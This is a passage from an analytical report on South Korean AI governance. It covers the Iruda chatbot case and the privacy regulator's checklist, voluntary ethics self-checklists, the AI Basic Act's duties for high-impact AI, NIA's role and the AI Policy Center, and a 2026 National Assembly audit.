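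The privacy regulator's checklist is much better on this point. The Commission published it on 31 May 2021, a month after the penalty, and The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident* presents it as a response to the case. The Korean edition has 16 items with 54 points to confirm, and it separates legal duties, which can bring a penalty if breached, from recommendations. It also contains a model consent request for a chatbot, in which the company should name the data, such as conversations from a particular social network, state that it will use them to train the chatbot for a particular service, and give a time limit. The Commission also describes a request that fails, in which a company puts a broad purpose in its privacy policy, links to the policy and treats users as having agreed even though they never looked at it.

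A developer may sometimes use data without consent after pseudonymising it, which means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. The law allows this for scientific research, and the Commission accepts that developing AI can qualify. Running a commercial service generally does not qualify. Removing the speakers' names from chat logs is not enough, because people mention other people's names and private affairs in their messages.

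**Hateful remarks.** The questions on protected attributes should have prompted the team to consider which groups its data might insult. To help developers choose these attributes, the guidebook reproduces sample lists from an ISO standard, IBM and Google. Together, the lists cover age, sex, race, religion, disability, income and marital status, but not sexual orientation. A team that copied them could have ticked yes and still overlooked sexual minorities, the group Iruda later insulted.

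Requirement 11 calls for a safe mode, and suggests as one option a system that recognises malicious input from users and refuses it. It also includes a way for users to report problems and a procedure for handling reports of prejudice or discrimination. These measures could have limited the sexual conversations and alerted the company sooner, though they would not have cleaned up the training data.

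Scatter Lab brought Iruda back in October 2022. The new version generates its own sentences instead of repeating ones that people wrote, and the company pseudonymised the personal information in its training data. It also introduced a measure against abuse based on its chatbot checklist, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. In a random sample, 99.56% of replies were safe, against a target of 99%, but about one unsafe reply in every 230 is still a lot for a chatbot that people talk to every day. The relaunch is nevertheless the clearest case of a Korean ethics checklist changing a product, though the company had already paid a fine and lost its first version.

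### Who uses the tools?

At the meeting in May 2023, KISDI shared cases of companies that had applied the self-checklist to chatbots, writing tools and video. The head of Genesis Lab, which hosted the meeting, reported on the company's use of the guidebook. Naver and LG discussed their own ethics codes instead. This fits the idea that the government's tools matter most to firms without the staff to write their own codes.

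These examples come from events the ministry organised, where the companies had a strong incentive to present themselves well. The press reports name a handful of firms and give no totals, so they show that some companies have tried the tools but not how many have.

*A Study on Policy Instrument for the Development of Ethical AI-based Services* (2023) used interviews with AI companies to explore which government measures would encourage firms to adopt the ethics standards and self-checklists voluntarily. It started from the premise that such measures had received too little attention in the debate over AI ethics.

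### Is an unverified checklist worth having?

Self-assessment is open to criticism because the people who fill in the list usually want the product to go ahead, and nobody outside the company needs to see their answers. Answering "no" has no consequence in itself. The list is also voluntary, so an organisation can ignore it. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights organisations, report that Korean civil society's concerns include AI hiring systems that public institutions introduced without properly assessing their risks and performance.

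The best argument for the guidebook is that it helps small firms. A start-up with a few engineers is unlikely to read the ISO standards on bias and robustness, let alone pay for an audit. The guidebook gives it a free summary in Korean, arranged in the order its engineers work. Many failures also come from things nobody thought about, and a list helps with those even if no one checks the answers.

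The objection is therefore weaker when a company uses the checklist to find its own mistakes, which is a reasonable use. But a completed checklist is poor evidence for a customer, a regulator or a rejected job applicant, because they cannot tell whether the company answered carefully. They need an outside assessor or a law that someone enforces. An easy improvement would be to require a document or test result for every yes. This would take a small firm some time, but it would give a later assessor something to examine.

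## What does the agency do under the AI Basic Act?

MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act, and its minister decides whether a disputed system counts as high-impact AI. NIA helps the ministry run that procedure and co-wrote the guideline for classifying systems. In 2026 NIA also became the AI Policy Center, whose work includes studying how AI affects society and how the law should change.

### Which duties the Act creates

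The Act applies to "AI business operators", which are either developers, who build AI and supply it to others, or businesses that offer products based on a developer's AI. According to the law firm Shin & Kim in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), Wrtn, whose writing service runs on AI models, may be an operator of the second kind, while someone who makes a film with OpenAI's video generator is only a user and has no duties as an operator.

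The heaviest duties concern high-impact AI. A system belongs in this category if it works in a listed field and could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The Act lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- healthcare
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan screening and similar judgements about individuals
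- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school

The government can add fields by decree. Defining this category was one of NIA's tasks under the 2021 strategy.

The table shows the duties and penalties that matter here, based on DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide.

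| Article | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| 31(2) and (3) | Label AI-generated output, and label deepfakes clearly | MSIT can investigate and order a correction; fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring the order |
| 33 | Review in advance whether a system is high-impact | No separate fine |
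| 34 | Take safety and reliability measures for high-impact AI | Investigation and order, then a fine, as for labelling |
| 35 | Try to assess a high-impact product's effects on basic rights before offering it | No fine |

A company with poor safety measures therefore gets a chance to correct them before being fined, whereas one that fails to give advance notice can be fined immediately. Fines of either kind are unlikely before 22 January 2027, because MSIT said in November 2025 that it would not impose them for at least a year after the Act took effect.

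Article 27 of the Act provides for the 2026 Ethics Principles, but these penalties do not apply to them. This matters most for unfair bias. DLA Piper points out that the Act has no clear rule against it, so companies still have to look mainly to the voluntary texts and other laws.

#### Safety measures

Article 34 requires a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, protection for users, human oversight and written records of these measures. The explanation should cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, as far as technically possible. Operators have to publish the main points at their premises or on their website, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. They can leave out trade secrets. They must keep the records for five years.

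MSIT's guideline on operators' duties (고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인) is fairly lenient towards small firms. Existing staff can take on risk management alongside other work, and human oversight doesn't require watching a system around the clock. A business that buys a system and leaves its functions largely unchanged can rely on the measures its developer has already taken. But a business that builds a high-impact product on a general-purpose model counts as a developer.

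The guideline is not binding, although the duties it explains are. It matches the questions in the development guidebook by MSIT and TTA to the duties in Article 34, alongside the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. A firm that has worked through the guidebook has therefore done some of the preparation for Article 34.

### Who issued the guidelines of January 2026?

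DLA Piper reports that NIA published practical guidelines on high-impact AI, generative AI and domestic agents on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. Other sources credit the ministry (MSIT). Shin & Kim write that MSIT announced five guidelines, on transparency, safety, the classification of high-impact AI, operators' duties and impact assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* also names MSIT as the source of the guideline on operators' duties.

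The documents support a narrower role for NIA. The impact assessment guideline (인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인) cites the classification guideline as a joint work of MSIT and NIA, while the operators' guideline lists NIA alone as the source of the classification guideline. The classification guideline is the only one of the five with good evidence of NIA's authorship. The introduction to the operators' guideline states that MSIT prepared it. KISDI is the ministry's specialist body for impact assessments and advises companies on the guideline and the procedure. NIA may have "published" the other four only in the sense that they appeared on its website, as the drafts had in 2025.

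**High-impact AI.** Article 33 allows the minister to issue criteria and examples, and the classification guideline (고영향 인공지능 판단 가이드라인) is meant to provide them. Operators use it for their own review before they consider asking the ministry. MSIT adopted a revised version on 29 January, a week after the first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*.

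The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*, which attributes the transparency guideline to MSIT, reports that companies have some flexibility in labelling AI-generated content while it stays inside their own service, but must mark it clearly once it leaves. Deepfakes always need a label that people can recognise, though under the Act the label on an artistic work should not spoil the audience's enjoyment of it.

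**Domestic agents.** A foreign operator with no address or office in Korea must appoint an agent there if it is large enough, for example if its revenue exceeds one trillion won. The agent can ask MSIT to classify a system and helps the operator carry out its safety duties. An operator that fails to appoint one can be fined up to 30 million won.

### A hiring tool under the high-impact test

Suppose a software company sells the tool from the earlier example, which ranks job applicants by comparing them with an employer's past staff.

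The company first has to work out who is responsible. The impact assessment guideline gives the example of a tool for assessing pupils, where the business that sells it is the operator, the school is the user and the pupil is the "affected person". By the same reasoning, the software company here is the operator and has the duty to review the tool, while the employer is the user and the applicant is the affected person.

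The company next checks whether its field is on the list. Hiring is, but the Act covers only judgements or evaluations that seriously affect someone's rights and obligations. It probably wouldn't cover a program that books interview rooms. Ranking applicants is clearly an evaluation, so the company must then consider how seriously the ranking affects them.

An AI service in a listed field is not automatically high-impact. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a lawyer's guide, recommends recording how the service affects people's safety and rights, how often harm may occur and how the customer uses the output in real decisions. MSIT similarly considers the seriousness and frequency of the risk and the particular features of the field.

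The rights at stake with the ranking tool are easy to identify. The impact assessment guideline mentions hiring software that keeps out applicants from certain backgrounds, which affects their freedom to choose an occupation. It also warns of discrimination through proxies, which here could include the name of a women's university. If an employer automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half of the ranking, the tool should count as high-impact. Its status is less clear if a recruiter reads every application and looks at the ranking only afterwards. The software company may not know how its customers use the ranking, and a customer could change its practice after the purchase. It is therefore safer to classify the tool by the most consequential use it allows.

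If the company is still unsure, it can ask MSIT. The guideline reproduces the procedure from the draft of the Act's enforcement decree:

1. The company sends a description of the product, an outline of the training data and material showing how the system works in use and what results it gives.
2. The ministry replies within 30 days, which it can extend once by up to another 30. It may consult an expert committee.
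3. A company that disagrees has ten days to ask for a second decision. This time the ministry must consult the committee, and it again has 30 days to reply.

A company does not have to ask whether its tool is high-impact. If it already thinks so, it can start on its duties, and if it decides otherwise, it can sell the tool without anyone's approval. This spares the ministry from examining every product, but it also leaves the first decision to the company, which has the most to gain from deciding that its tool is not high-impact. A company that wrongly decides this takes some risk, because it would probably also fail to give advance notice, which can lead to a fine.

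Once the tool counts as high-impact, the company has to tell the employer so in advance and take the measures in Article 34. The operators' guideline includes a sample set of safety documents for hiring. The notice duty helps the rejected applicant less, because Article 31 requires notice to users and the user here is the employer. Article 3 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI result, where this is technically and reasonably possible. But applicants who don't know that software ranked them have little reason to ask for an explanation.

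The company should also try to assess the tool's effects on basic rights before selling it, either itself or through a third party. The assessor would identify the people affected, write scenarios in which the tool could harm them, judge how likely each scenario is and plan improvements. The company is only required to make an effort, but public bodies must give priority to assessed products, so a company that wants to sell them hiring software has a commercial reason to do the assessment. This partly addresses civil society's concern about unassessed hiring systems in public institutions, though public bodies can still buy such systems.

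### The AI Policy Center

The government designated NIA as the AI Policy Center under Article 11 of the Act on 29 April 2026, according to Han Jeong-ho's *AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발* (2026), and the center opened at NIA's office in central Seoul on 30 June. NIA is the only body with this designation. Kim Dong-won's *AI 격차가 삶의 격차로 이어질 수도* (2026), published in November, dates the designation to June. April is more likely to be right, since Han gives an exact day and wrote at the time of the opening. The June date probably comes from confusing the designation with the opening.

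The center has 59 staff in five teams and four functions:

- **Policy development.** It supports the national AI master plan and helps public bodies to design AI projects, estimate their budgets and manage them.
- **Impact analysis.** It plans to measure AI's effects on the economy, employment, industry, safety and inclusion, and to collect the same data over several years so that changes become visible.
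- **Trend analysis.** It reports on AI policy and technology in Korea and abroad. It also supplies Korean data to international rankings such as Stanford University's AI Index.
- **Legal research.** It supports work on the Act's decrees and guidelines and on the system for confirming high-impact AI.

The last function brings NIA closest to regulation, since companies' requests to MSIT go through the system that the center helps to run. The first function requires NIA to measure the harm AI may do, while NIA also helps the government spread AI through the public sector, so its findings could be inconvenient for its own projects. Publishing the methods and raw data would make the results easier to trust.

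NIA already had some experience of legal research, having run a forum on law for the "intelligent information society" since 2019. Kim Dong-won reports that the forum met at Hanyang University on 27 November 2026 to discuss users' rights, protection for vulnerable groups and international cooperation on unequal access to AI, with Supreme Court justice Lee Sook-yeon as the main speaker.

### The audit of October 2026

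The National Assembly inspects government bodies every autumn. At NIA's hearing on 15 October 2026, Kim Sun-min, a lawmaker from the Rebuilding Korea Party, argued that the agency lacked the means for its new tasks. Lee Na-yeon's *AI 사회적 영향 조사에 노동자 배제* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The lawmaker first complained that all eight NIA employees responsible for high-impact AI also had other duties. Under the agency's own plan, high-impact AI made up only 30% of their work. If that figure refers to their working time, it amounts to between two and three full-time posts for a category that covers ten fields, from nuclear safety to school assessment. NIA had not asked for extra staff for 2026 or 2027. Its president, Kim Hyeong-cheol, admitted that staffing had fallen short and said he would consider an increase.

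Kim Sun-min also criticised NIA's survey of AI's social impact, which is part of the center's second function. The survey questions executives and personnel managers at 500 companies about jobs and other subjects. NIA had planned to question workers as well, but dropped them from the final design. Of the seven experts who reviewed the questions, only one specialised in employment.

This is a serious flaw in the survey's design. Managers are among the best sources on how many people they expect to hire or dismiss. They are a much weaker source on how AI changes the work itself or how employees experience being monitored by it, two of the effects that Choi Hyo-kyung mentions in *AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서* (2026). Managers may also not want to tell a government agency about planned job cuts.

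The survey's proposed budget for 2027 is 430 million won, 14% less than in 2026 and less than a thousandth of NIA's total budget in 2024. This budget would make it harder to add a survey of workers. Several ministries share responsibility for jobs and daily life, so the lawmaker wanted MSIT to take charge of the whole process, from collecting and analysing data to using the results in policy and checking that planned measures were carried out.

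Eom Yeol, who heads MSIT's AI policy office, promised a meeting in December to give labour a larger role and said the ministry would set up a system to coordinate the work. Choi reports that NIA and the ministry also promised to improve the survey. But a December meeting comes too late for the current round, because NIA was due to publish the results that month.

NIA had apparently not released them by 5 December. On 3 December, KISDI presented a different survey, which readers could easily mistake for NIA's. Lee Jeong-han's *국민 66% "AI로 韓 경제 성장할 것"* (2026) reports that 66% of KISDI's respondents expected AI to make the Korean economy grow, but only 25% expected their own household to be better off.
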